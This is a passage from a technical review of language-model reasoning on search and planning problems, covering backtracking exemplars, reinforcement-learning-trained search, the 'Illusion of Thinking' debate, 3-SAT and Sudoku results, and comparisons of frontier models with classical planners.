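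Goedecke also objects that Zhao and colleagues never compare their models with people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their own field. This is a fair objection to the word "mirage", which implies some standard of real reasoning. It is a weaker objection to the length results, because someone who could reliably apply F1 and then F2 would have no trouble with F2 alone.

In the most important objection here, Goedecke argues that applying F1 to a string is computation, whereas reasoning means choosing between several options and dropping one that isn't working. Reasoning models do this constantly, with phrases such as "wait, what if we tried", but a model trained on letter strings doesn't need to. The tall stacks, long additions and coin flips don't require it either, because at each point there is one correct next step, which an exemplar can show.

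## Do worked examples that show the search itself work better?

An exemplar for a search problem can't simply show the correct next step, but it can show someone trying steps, reaching dead ends and going back. In *Algorithm of Thoughts*, Bilgehan Sel and four colleagues at Virginia Tech put such exemplars in the prompt, aiming to get a model to do in one call what tree of thoughts does with a program and many calls.

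### A worked example with dead ends

One of their worked examples solves the game with 4, 9, 10 and 13. The table shows its trace, lightly edited. Once only two numbers are left, the trace lists what they can make.

| Step | Numbers left | What the last two can make |
|---|---|---|
| First try: 13 − 4 = 9 | 9, 9, 10 | |
| 10 + 9 = 19 | 9, 19 | 28, 10, 171 |
| 10 − 9 = 1 | 1, 9 | 10, 8, 9 |
| 10 × 9 = 90 | 9, 90 | 99, 81, 810 |
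| 9 + 9 = 18 | 10, 18 | 28, 8, 180 |
| 9 − 9 = 0 | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |
| 9 × 9 = 81 | 10, 81 | 91, 71, 810 |
| 9 ÷ 9 = 1 | 1, 10 | 11, 9, 10 |
| Second try: 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | |
| 13 + 9 = 22 | 6, 22 | 28, 16, 132 |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | 10, 2, **24** |

The trace then combines the steps of the successful branch into one expression, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Unlike a chain-of-thought exemplar, this example first tries 13 − 4, which can't lead to 24, works through what follows, and drops it.

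To make the exemplars, the researchers solved games themselves and wrote down the steps they tried. They picked some of these records at random and gave them a uniform layout. The first steps tried are ones a person found promising, so the exemplars also reflect some human judgement about where to look. The prompt includes instructions not to give up, because every game has a solution, and to avoid steps that give fractions or negative numbers. Avoiding fractions keeps the traces short, but it prevents the model from solving games such as 3, 3, 8 and 8, whose only solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3).

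A small experiment had made the group suspicious of exemplars that contain only successes. They gave text-davinci-003 several correct equations with the same result, such as 15 − 5 = 10 and 8 + 2 = 10, and then asked for 11 − 2. Accuracy fell steeply as they added more such equations. The model seemed to repeat the result from the examples instead of calculating.

### One call against a hundred

The group tested GPT-4 on the 100 games that Yao and colleagues had used for tree of thoughts.

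| Method | Games solved, percent | Calls per game | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 7.3 | 1 | 164 | 18 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 4.0 | 1 | 421 | 46 |
| External search | 69 | 109 | 13,900 | 5,500 |
| Search exemplars | 71 | 1 | 5,450 | 998 |

Yao and colleagues reported 74 percent for their external search, so the two methods tied on accuracy. But the search exemplars needed only one call and less than a fifth as many written tokens. The comparison with chain-of-thought prompting is not quite even, because the published search prompt contains ten exemplars, although the group reports using five for each method. The extra exemplars are unlikely to explain a gap of 67 points.

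A thousand tokens is far too few for a complete search of a game, so GPT-4 must have found good first moves fairly early. The group also found that the model visited fewer positions than an ordinary depth-first search program, which they attribute to the model's intuition. The program chose its next move by a uniform rule, while the model had its own sense of numbers and exemplars that started from promising moves.

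The most useful variation shortened the exemplars so that each showed a single first move and then tried ways of combining the remaining three numbers, without going back to change the first move. GPT-4 still solved 48 percent of the games, close to the 45 percent that tree of thoughts reached when the program kept only one position at a time. This again suggests that much of the gain comes from looking ahead. Returning to a different first move would then account for the rise from 48 to 71 percent. Exemplars with three to five extra failed tries made the model's traces longer and its success rate somewhat lower.

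GPT-4 failed 29 games. It ran out of tokens in 9 of them, and in 7 others it found a solution but then wrote the final expression incorrectly or kept searching.

Prompting with worked examples that showed the search got 52 percent of the words right on small crosswords, using two model calls per puzzle. That is better than the 46.5 percent the group gives for external search, but worse than the 60 percent Yao and colleagues reported for it.

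### Models that could not follow the exemplars

Claude 3 solved 68 percent of the games and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 55 percent when their examples showed a search, compared with 6 percent each under standard prompting. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 3 percent whether its examples showed a straight path or a search.

The group then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 900 examples. It reached 12 percent with straight traces and 63 percent with search traces. So the weaker model could learn to search from such traces, but it needed fine-tuning on hundreds of them. Exemplars with backtracking had not helped text-davinci-002 on Saparov and He's logic puzzles either. Search exemplars seem to help only models that can already follow them.

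### Writing down where things stand

Three of the researchers then turned to planning puzzles, where their method did much less well. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025), in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, found that the model lost track of the current position as its trace grew, an error they call state hallucination. In Blocksworld, for example, it would choose an action that fitted a different arrangement of the blocks. To counter this, they had the worked examples restate the current position at regular intervals.

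In one worked example, B stands on C while A and D are on the table, and the goal is a single stack with A on B on D on C. The trace first picks up D to put it on C, but C is covered, so it backtracks. It moves B to the table and records that all four blocks are on the table. It then builds the stack, restating the full arrangement after each block.

The table gives GPT-4's scores, in percent, on four tasks. Logistics is about delivering packages by truck and plane. List Functions asks for the rule that turns one list into another, and ACRE asks which objects switch on a machine. For the last column, a program checked the model's answer and sent back any errors so the model could try again.

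| Task | Chain-of-thought exemplars | Search exemplars | Search exemplars that restate the position | External checking program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 35 | 45 | 82 | 82 |
| Logistics | 14 | 24 | 80 | 70 |
| List Functions | 38 | 58 | 84 | 70 |
| ACRE | 28 | 46 | 72 | 52 |

People solve about 78 percent of the Blocksworld problems. The gain from restating positions also depended on the model. LLaMA 3.1 with 70 billion parameters solved 6 percent with chain-of-thought exemplars and 52 percent with restated positions, while the 8-billion-parameter version went from 4 to 5 percent.

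In one weaker baseline, GPT-4 criticised and revised its own plans up to ten times and scored 39 percent on Blocksworld. That figure may be too low, because one of the four examples of criticism in the prompt calls a correct plan invalid.

To see why restating the position helps, Sel and colleagues followed LLaMA 3.1 70B through 200 Logistics problems with long solutions. At each depth they sampled 20 of the positions the model assumed and compared them with the positions its own actions would have produced. Restating the position greatly reduced the mismatches. It lets the model look at the last summary instead of working out where everything is from the whole list of past actions each time it chooses a new one. Zhou and colleagues had used the same idea in their addition exemplars, which copied out the remaining digits at every step.

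Sel and colleagues also tested whether it matters which steps the exemplar explores, apart from the effect of restating the position. They replaced the human searches with artificial ones that randomly mixed pieces of one successful attempt and four failed ones, and always ended with the steps that reach the goal. GPT-4 did almost as well with the random searches as with the human ones, solving 70 against 71 percent of the Game of 24 problems and 44 against 45 percent of the Blocksworld problems. Restating the position with human searches gave 84 percent on Blocksworld, about the same as restating it with random ones. So nearly all the improvement came from restating the position. The experiments with invalid exemplars had a similar result, in that the layout of a trace mattered more than its logic.

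Much of this may not be search. Five of the six Blocksworld exemplars that Sel and colleagues published put every block on the table and then build the goal, which is the general procedure that Stechly and colleagues also showed GPT-4. Two of the six include a backtrack, but each time only because a covered block makes a move illegal. Logistics also has few real choices, since a package's start and destination largely fix its route. The jump from 45 to 82 percent is good evidence that exemplars can teach a model to keep track of a long plan. The Game of 24 is better evidence about search because its wrong moves are legal, so a model can't rule them out just by checking the rules.

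### Harder problems and reasoning models

Xia and colleagues tested worked examples of search on two reasoning models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. They chose these models because users can turn on or off the thinking mode, in which the model writes long traces.

The experiment used 100 problems from each of four tasks, all at the hardest level, where earlier tests had found success rates below 5 percent. Two of the tasks are NP-hard. In Vertex Cover, the model must choose a limited number of points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. In 3-Dimensional Matching, it must choose triples from a list so that no item is used twice. The other two are planning problems written in ordinary language. In Trip Planning, the model must order ten European cities so that each stay has the right length, fixed appointments fall in the right city and a direct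 flight connects each city to the next. Meeting Planning is a similar problem about arranging to see friends during a day.

The answers-only prompt had five solved problems, and the other two had one each, with a trace. The Trip Planning example is a 16-day trip through six cities. Its straight trace starts in Edinburgh, and every step succeeds. The search trace starts in Riga, and all five flights it tries from there break a fixed date. It then backtracks to start from Edinburgh, rejects Copenhagen and Brussels as the next stop, and continues from Milan.

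The depth-first trace shows a reliable method but not an especially clever one, since a person could solve this example with hardly any search. The appointments fix Milan on days 4–5, Copenhagen on days 5–8 and Vilnius on days 10–14, which leaves gaps of four, three and three days. Only Edinburgh needs four days, so it comes first. Riga must fill the middle gap, because the list has a flight from Riga to Vilnius but none back.

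These are the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, as problems solved out of 100.

| Task | Answers only | Straight trace | Search trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex Cover | 2 | 21 | 31 |
| 3-Dimensional Matching | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Trip Planning | 4 | 26 | 40 |
| Meeting Planning | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| All four | 8 | 57 | 106 |

With thinking mode off, neither model solved more than 3 percent of any task in a single attempt, whatever the prompt. When Claude had three attempts and only the best counted, its score on Trip Planning rose to 9 percent at most. Worked examples that showed a search therefore helped little on these problems unless the model could also write a long trace of its own. GPT-4 had managed the Game of 24 without a thinking mode, but a search in that game fits in about a thousand tokens.

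Qwen3 in thinking mode stayed near zero on both NP-hard tasks, solving at most 2 of 100 Vertex Cover problems. Its Trip Planning score rose from 0 to 24 with the straight trace and to 30 with the search trace. Its Meeting Planning score rose from 0 to 1 with the straight trace and to 8 with the search trace. Xia and colleagues suspect that the model does poorly on abstract numerical problems.

They claim improvements of up to 30 times. Their tables show ratios that large when thinking mode is switched on, which raised Claude from 1 to 31 on Vertex Cover with the search trace in the prompt. When thinking mode was on throughout and only the prompt changed, Claude's largest gain was from 1 to 20.

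### How strong is the evidence?

With 100 problems per score, chance alone can produce sizeable gaps. The standard error is the usual measure of this, and a gap of less than about two standard errors could easily be luck. For two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on $n$ problems, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

On Vertex Cover, the search trace scored 31 and the straight trace scored 21. The standard error is about 6 points, so the gap is 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence by itself. The gap between 2 and 21 is 4.4 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

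Claude did better with the search trace on all four tasks, and the combined totals, 106 against 57 out of 400, differ by about 4.4 standard errors. Qwen3's totals, 41 against 27, differ by 1.8 standard errors. So showing the search very probably helped Claude, and may or may not have helped Qwen3. Both models gained from having a worked trace at all, although nearly all of Qwen3's gain came from Trip Planning.

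The cause of each gain is less certain than its size. The prompts with traces also list the constraints one by one and include rules such as that the last day in one city is also the first day in the next, which a model given the answers-only prompt has to infer from the solved itineraries. Some of Claude's rise from 8 to 57 may therefore come from clearer instructions. The rise from 57 to 106 is easier to interpret because only the trace changes. But the search trace is also longer, and it is the only one that shows a failed check, so a model could learn from it to test each date more carefully without learning to backtrack.

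### Why exemplars help here and hurt in mathematics competitions

Wang and colleagues had found that worked examples lowered reasoning models' scores on AIME. Three differences could explain why Xia and colleagues found the opposite.

Their exemplars belong to the same family of problems as the test questions. Every Trip Planning problem has the same rules, so a method that works for six cities also works for ten, though it takes longer. The program that picked the AIME exemplars chose them by their wording, which is a poor guide to the method a mathematics problem needs, as Chung and colleagues also found.

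A second difference is how much the model has trained on similar problems. Models train on large amounts of competition mathematics, and an exemplar may steer them away from a better method they have already learned. They have probably trained on much less trip planning under these particular rules, so the exemplar supplies something they lack.

Claude's score also had little room to fall, since it solved just 8 of the 400 problems with answers only. The models Wang and colleagues tested on AIME already solved between a third and a half of the problems, so their scores could fall much further.

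Two smaller studies support the view that exemplars should match the form of the question. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) tested whether models can infer general rules from observations about a hierarchy of concepts. Eight exemplars with hierarchies as tall as the question's improved answers on the taller ones, while exemplars with the simplest hierarchy brought no significant gain. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) altered exemplars for sentiment analysis, logic and word problems while keeping every answer correct. Accuracy often fell, most of all for smaller models and harder tasks, and on one sentiment task it sometimes fell below the score with no exemplars.

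These explanations would be easy to test against each other. An experiment could give a current reasoning model a family of search problems, with the same written rules in every prompt, and compare four kinds of prompt. One would have no exemplar, one an exemplar that goes straight to the solution, one an exemplar that shows the search, and one a similarly worded search exemplar from another family. Each kind of prompt would need about 300 problems to reliably distinguish a success rate of 21 percent from one of 31 percent.

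The closest tests from 2026 don't directly compare prompts whose worked examples show the search with prompts whose examples don't. Chung and colleagues found that with 128 exemplars in the prompt, switching off thinking mode lowered Qwen3-14B's geometry score by 7 points. That agrees with Xia and colleagues that exemplars and long traces work well together, but none of their tasks is a search problem. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) compares straight paths with paths that include failures and returns, on Blocksworld. A model trained only on correct paths solved 29 percent of the problems, and one also trained to recover from mistakes solved 50 percent. The untrained model solved none, although it backtracked 114 times per problem on average. These paths were in the training data, so the result doesn't show whether they would help in a prompt.

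## How well do models trained to reason handle search problems?

A worked example shows a model one search, but training can teach it to search routinely, trying a step, checking it and going back, without any example in the prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many traces for each practice problem, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely, without anyone having to write out a search for the model to copy.

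### Why reasoning traces grow longer

Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, studied when this kind of training leads a model to search. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 with a varying target. The model was better at checking whether an equation hits the target than at finding one that does. Allowing longer traces in training led it to write longer traces and score higher. The trained model also kept solving more games when it could write 8 to 16 times as many tokens as in training.

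On long multiplication, by contrast, the same model was poor at checking its own products. Its traces did not grow steadily, and 16 times as many tokens raised its accuracy by at most two points. The group then fine-tuned it on examples of a larger reasoning model doing multiplications and checking its intermediate results. After that, reinforcement learning again produced longer traces and better scores.

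A simple formula explains the difference. Suppose every attempt fails with probability p, the attempts are independent, and the model always recognises a right answer. A trace with k attempts then fails with probability

$$p^k$$

GPT-4 failed in 96 percent of its attempts at the Game of 24 when it wrote a single trace. At that rate, a trace containing 17 attempts would have an even chance of reaching a correct answer. The extra attempts don't help a model that can't check its answers, because it can't tell which one is right. Seating plans, Sudoku and 3-SAT should suit models trained to reason, since their answers are hard to find and easy to check.

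Real attempts are not independent. GPT-4, for example, repeated the same bad moves a hundred times. Reinforcement learning also seems to reduce this repetition. Setlur and colleagues trained a model with and without the part of the method that makes failed traces less likely. Without it, the model tried fewer distinct equations in Countdown, and more of its long traces on mathematics problems ended in a stream of repeated text. They argue that penalising short failed traces shifts probability towards longer traces that check again or try something else. A model that only imitates correct traces learns to stop at about the length of those traces.

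### One long search or many short attempts?

Researchers can also train a model on written searches. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Tian Qin and three colleagues tested whether this helps by training small transformers from scratch on Countdown and Sudoku. One version of the training text recorded a full depth-first search, including dead ends, while the other kept only the steps that led to the solution.

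A model trained on full records searches within one long trace, while a model trained on solutions writes short answers, so the group sampled many short answers and counted a success if any was right. They gave both models the same amount of computation. This is stricter than giving them the same number of tokens, because a transformer processes the whole preceding trace for each token it generates. By their formula, one trace of 4,096 tokens takes their Countdown model about 40 percent more computation than eight traces of 512 tokens.

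| | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on the way to a solution | 3 | 50 to 60 |
| Puzzles in the training data | 500,000 | 2.8 million |
| Share the search program itself solved, percent | 57 | 98 |
| Better at equal computation | Many short attempts | One long search |

The number of choices probably explains much of the difference between Countdown and Sudoku. A solver that chooses correctly nine times in ten gets three choices in a row right 73 percent of the time, but 55 in a row only 0.3 percent of the time. A few fresh attempts are therefore usually enough in Countdown, but Sudoku would take hundreds, so it is less work to go back and change the wrong digit.

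Qin and colleagues tested this by changing the depth of both puzzles. They made a deeper version of Countdown with eight numbers, in which the first four must produce the fifth before the rest can reach the target. In this version, the advantage of short attempts shrank and sometimes reversed. On Sudokus with about ten more cells filled in, the advantage of searching shrank for their 38-million-parameter model, but a smaller model showed no clear trend.

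The Countdown search model was also limited by the program whose records it learned from, which solved only 57 percent of games. The model made about as many mistakes per game as the program, and larger versions did no better. The records were also longer than they needed to be. When the group left out one step that the model could work out without writing it down, the model solved 124 of 200 test games instead of 102, roughly the same as the short attempts.

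Reinforcement learning on the same games then raised the search model's success rate to nearly 70 percent, well above that of the program it had learned from. The model trained on solutions got better at its first attempt, solving about two in five games that way, but its attempts became so similar that sampling more of them helped little. So the model that had learned to backtrack, even clumsily, gained more from further training.

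Training on failures can also help a model backtrack better. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, the untrained model backtracked often in Blocksworld, but only 5 percent of its backtracks received the study's top grade. After training on mistakes and recoveries, the model backtracked between four and five times per problem, and 14 percent of its backtracks received that grade. A version trained only on correct solutions almost never backtracked.

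### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

These were small models trained on one puzzle. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tests how well large commercial reasoning models do as puzzles get larger. It uses the Tower of Hanoi, Blocks World, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row must swap sides by sliding into a gap or jumping over one another. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

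The group compared models with and without training to reason, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off. They took 25 samples at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. At medium sizes the reasoning models were ahead, and beyond a certain size both kinds scored zero. Near that point the reasoning models wrote shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left.

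In one variation, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt. The models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. The researchers found this striking because following a method should take less computation than discovering one. They concluded that these models do not develop reasoning that generalises beyond certain levels of complexity.

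Lawsen answered within days, in a comment mostly written by Claude Opus. Lawsen argues that the models reached the limit on answer length. At ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens hold the moves for 12 or 13 disks in Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen also argues that the study marked models wrong on impossible puzzles, because River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three. Finally, Lawsen notes that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the grading accepted any valid one.

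Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program in Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

The objection about impossible puzzles is right, and those results should not count. The objection about length explains less. Most models had collapsed before nine disks, as Lawsen concedes, and the 255 moves needed for eight disks use about 4 percent of the token allowance. Lawsen suggests that models stop early by choice, and quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That could explain unfinished lists but not wrong moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong at around move 100 with ten disks and before move 50 with twelve.

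The Lua programs show that the models know the method, which is a standard exercise in programming courses, but not that they can carry it out move by move. That the models already knew the method helps explain why putting it in the prompt changed nothing. For them, the Tower of Hanoi was a test of long, careful execution, like the tall stacks in Blocksworld, and gave little evidence about search.

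Small errors that add up over a long answer can also look like a sudden collapse in accuracy. If each move is right with probability 0.999 and the solver never corrects a mistake, these are its chances of a perfect solution.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2 |

The result that best survives the criticism is River Crossing with three pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed this puzzle, which can be solved in 11 moves, but was nearly perfect on a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31. Six people and a boat can each be on one of two banks, which makes at most 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, many of them forbidden. Neither the length of the answer nor the size of the search can therefore explain the failure. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

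Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended the exercise to nine puzzles, including Sudoku, graph colouring and Rubik's Cube, and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles but dropped steeply past some size, often by more than half. They take the steepness as a sign of brittle heuristics, because genuine algorithmic reasoning would degrade gradually. The table above counts against that inference. More tellingly, they also found that longer traces did not reliably lead to more correct answers, and that doing well on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

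### Short answers that take a search

A 3-SAT problem can require a lot of search even though its answer is only a list of true-or-false values. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) generated about 5,000 random formulas with up to 10 variables. Such formulas are hardest at about 4.27 clauses per variable, or 43 clauses for 10 variables, where they are as likely to have a solution as not.

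The group turned each formula into a restaurant order. For instance, Jay likes nachos and ratatouille but dislikes pie, and he is satisfied if the order includes nachos or ratatouille, or leaves out pie. The model must find an order that satisfies everyone or report that none exists.

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 did well on easy formulas but fell to about 10 percent on hard ones. Solved examples in the prompt made no difference on the hard formulas. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on the hard formulas than the other models did on the easy ones. R1 is V3 with further training to reason, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of that training.

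R1's traces show that it had learned to backtrack. It assigned a value to a variable, followed the consequences through the other clauses, and, when it reached a contradiction, returned to the choice that had caused it, sometimes jumping back several levels at once. GPT-4o followed a single path and never backtracked. R1's traces also grew with the size of the formula, while those of the other models stayed about the same length.

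R1 still made mistakes, many of them bookkeeping errors. It checked 47 of 48 clauses, or backtracked and then kept using a value it had discarded. It also stopped before trying every branch and wrongly concluded that a formula had no solution. It searched more systematically when the problem was written as a list of numbered clauses than when it was written as a menu. These problems are also small. Ten variables allow 1,024 assignments, while ordinary solvers handle thousands of variables without error. Hazra and colleagues advise pairing a model with such a solver.

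Sudoku was far harder for the same generation of models. In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025) gave random puzzles to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. No model solved any of them. R1 spent an average of 510 seconds on each puzzle and got 41 percent of the cells right, while GPT-4o took 1.6 seconds and got 45 percent right.

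Giannoulis and colleagues report that the reasoning models could not revise a wrong conclusion once they had drawn it. This conflicts with what R1 did on 3-SAT. A likely reason is that a Sudoku has many more open cells to track than the ten variables in the 3-SAT problems, which makes a mistake harder to trace.

The group then trained a transformer with 42 million parameters to solve Sudokus. The training text showed puzzles being solved by filling in cells with four simple rules, guessing when the rules ran out, and backtracking when a guess failed. The model solved 99 percent of random Sudokus and did as well on a variant of 3-SAT that is also NP-complete.

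A second version, trained only on guesses that turned out right, did even better. As with Countdown, a model that learns from records of wrong guesses also learns to make wrong guesses. Leaving wrong guesses out of the training data does little harm in Sudoku because, after the simple rules have been applied, one good guess is enough to solve about 99.8 percent of random puzzles.

So a transformer can search well without being large, but this one can do nothing else. Specialised training also works for planning. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on plans that obey safety rules, such as never putting a block on top of a fragile one. They report that these models beat far larger commercial ones on such tasks.

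### General models against planning programs

The best evidence on what general reasoning models can do without specialised training comes from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), first posted in November 2025 and later updated with newer models. Planning researchers have competed for decades to build programs that find action sequences, and the study compares language models with three of the best, including two winners from the 2023 International Planning Competition.

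The group took eight domains from that competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that no model could have seen them. Many are large. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks and can take more than 1,000 steps, whereas an earlier benchmark for language models had at most 5 blocks and plans of at most 16 steps. Plans of any length counted if a checking program found them valid. The models had one attempt per task and no tools, while the planners had 30 minutes on one processor core.

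The prompt described the domain and the task in a formal planning language and added a checklist of common errors. It also contained two exemplars from other domains, each a task and a finished plan with no reasoning. These show what a plan looks like but can't have taught a method for stacking blocks or pushing boxes, so success here must come mainly from training. Corrêa and colleagues did not vary the exemplars, so we can't tell from their results whether they helped.

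They also ran every task in an obfuscated form, with all names replaced by random strings, which does not affect the planners. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360.

| Solver | Standard | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
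| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The lead of 11 tasks over the best planner is less than one standard error, so the two are better described as level. The rise from 0 to 205 across three generations of GPT models is not in doubt. Corrêa and colleagues credit training for reasoning for the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. That is plausible, especially given the gap between R1 and V3 on 3-SAT, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also differ in other ways.

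The averages hide large differences between domains. Here "best planner" means whichever of the three solved the most tasks in that domain.

| Domain | Task | Best planner | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, minding allergies | 31 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
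| Floortile | Paint a pattern on a floor with robots | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors by elevator | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images with planetary rovers | 34 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 38 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
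| All | | 253 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

The models did best on tasks that can be solved by repeating a short routine. Spanner, for example, can be solved by picking up every spanner on the way to the gate. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the general procedure that Stechly and colleagues had to show GPT-4 in 2024, even though none of its exemplars contained it.

Of the eight domains, Sokoban is closest to the search problems in this report. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and one careless push can ruin the game many moves later. The best language models solved 15 of 45 tasks, and the best planner solved 22.

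Results on Rovers were even worse, but probably for another reason. Rovers is hard because it requires coordinating many vehicles over plans that can run to more than 1,000 steps. Plan length also seems to explain why Gemini missed nine Miconic tasks while the planners solved them all, even though an elevator can complete these tasks by simply fetching passengers one at a time.

Floortile is a useful check on that reading. Robots can't step on a painted tile, so painting in the wrong order leaves them stuck, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of these tasks than any planner. The plans are short, and those LAMA found have at most 62 steps. The model can evidently handle a domain with dead ends when it doesn't also have to keep track of hundreds of moves.

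Gemini's traces show that it regularly recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random strings in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never in the other four domains. Obfuscation made it lose seven tasks in each group of four, which suggests that its score did not depend on recognising the puzzle. It wrote much longer traces on the obfuscated tasks, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens. GPT-5 depended more on the names and lost a quarter of its solved tasks.

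The planners often finish in seconds with 8 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes on graphics processors. Corrêa and colleagues left out optimal planning, which requires finding a shortest plan, and say that ordinary planners still have a decisive advantage there.

### Finding a plan and ruling one out

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found that models' ability to find a plan improves at a very different rate from their ability to tell that a position can never occur. A solver needs only one route to the goal to find a plan, but it has to account for every possible route to a position to say that the position can never occur.

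They tested 11 open models with up to 27 billion parameters on a benchmark of eight kinds of planning question, with 130 questions of each kind. They analysed the answers like exam results, asking how many separate abilities are needed to explain which models get which questions right. Two abilities explained the answers better than one. The group calls the first operational reasoning, which covers questions about single steps, such as what an action changes or whether a given plan works. The second, structural enumeration, covers questions about the whole space of positions, such as whether the goal can be reached.

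Larger models were better at operational reasoning, and so were models that saw exemplars with traces and had thinking mode on, but neither change helped much with structural enumeration. The study tested the exemplars and thinking mode only together, so it can't separate their effects. An agent setup that let the models record visited positions and dead ends in files did no better than an ordinary trace for seven of the eight models on which the setup functioned.

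Writing code had helped with the Tower of Hanoi, but it lowered accuracy here. On questions about whether a position can be reached, Qwen3.5-27B was right 56.9 percent of the time with a trace, 35.4 percent when it wrote a program to list all the positions, and 70.0 percent when the researchers gave it the complete list. Most of the failed programs described the problem wrongly and so listed the wrong positions. Across all eight kinds of question, the model answered correctly whenever its own program produced a correct list, but its programs did so in only 325 of 1,040 cases.

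So writing code moves the difficulty from searching to translating the problem into a program. A famous puzzle like the Tower of Hanoi needs almost no translation. Huang and colleagues didn't test any commercial models, and stronger models write much better programs than a 27-billion-parameter one, so the loss from writing code may not apply to commercial models. The weakness in ruling things out may be more general. R1 seems to have the same problem on 3-SAT, where it called solvable formulas unsolvable after trying only some of the branches.

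Stronger models have come out since Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tests GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and seven others on 23,777 puzzles written by people. The models have no tools, so any trial and error has to happen in the reasoning trace. Testing those models on increasingly large Sokoban or River Crossing puzzles, with and without code, would show whether they still have the weaknesses that models showed in 2025 and early 2026.
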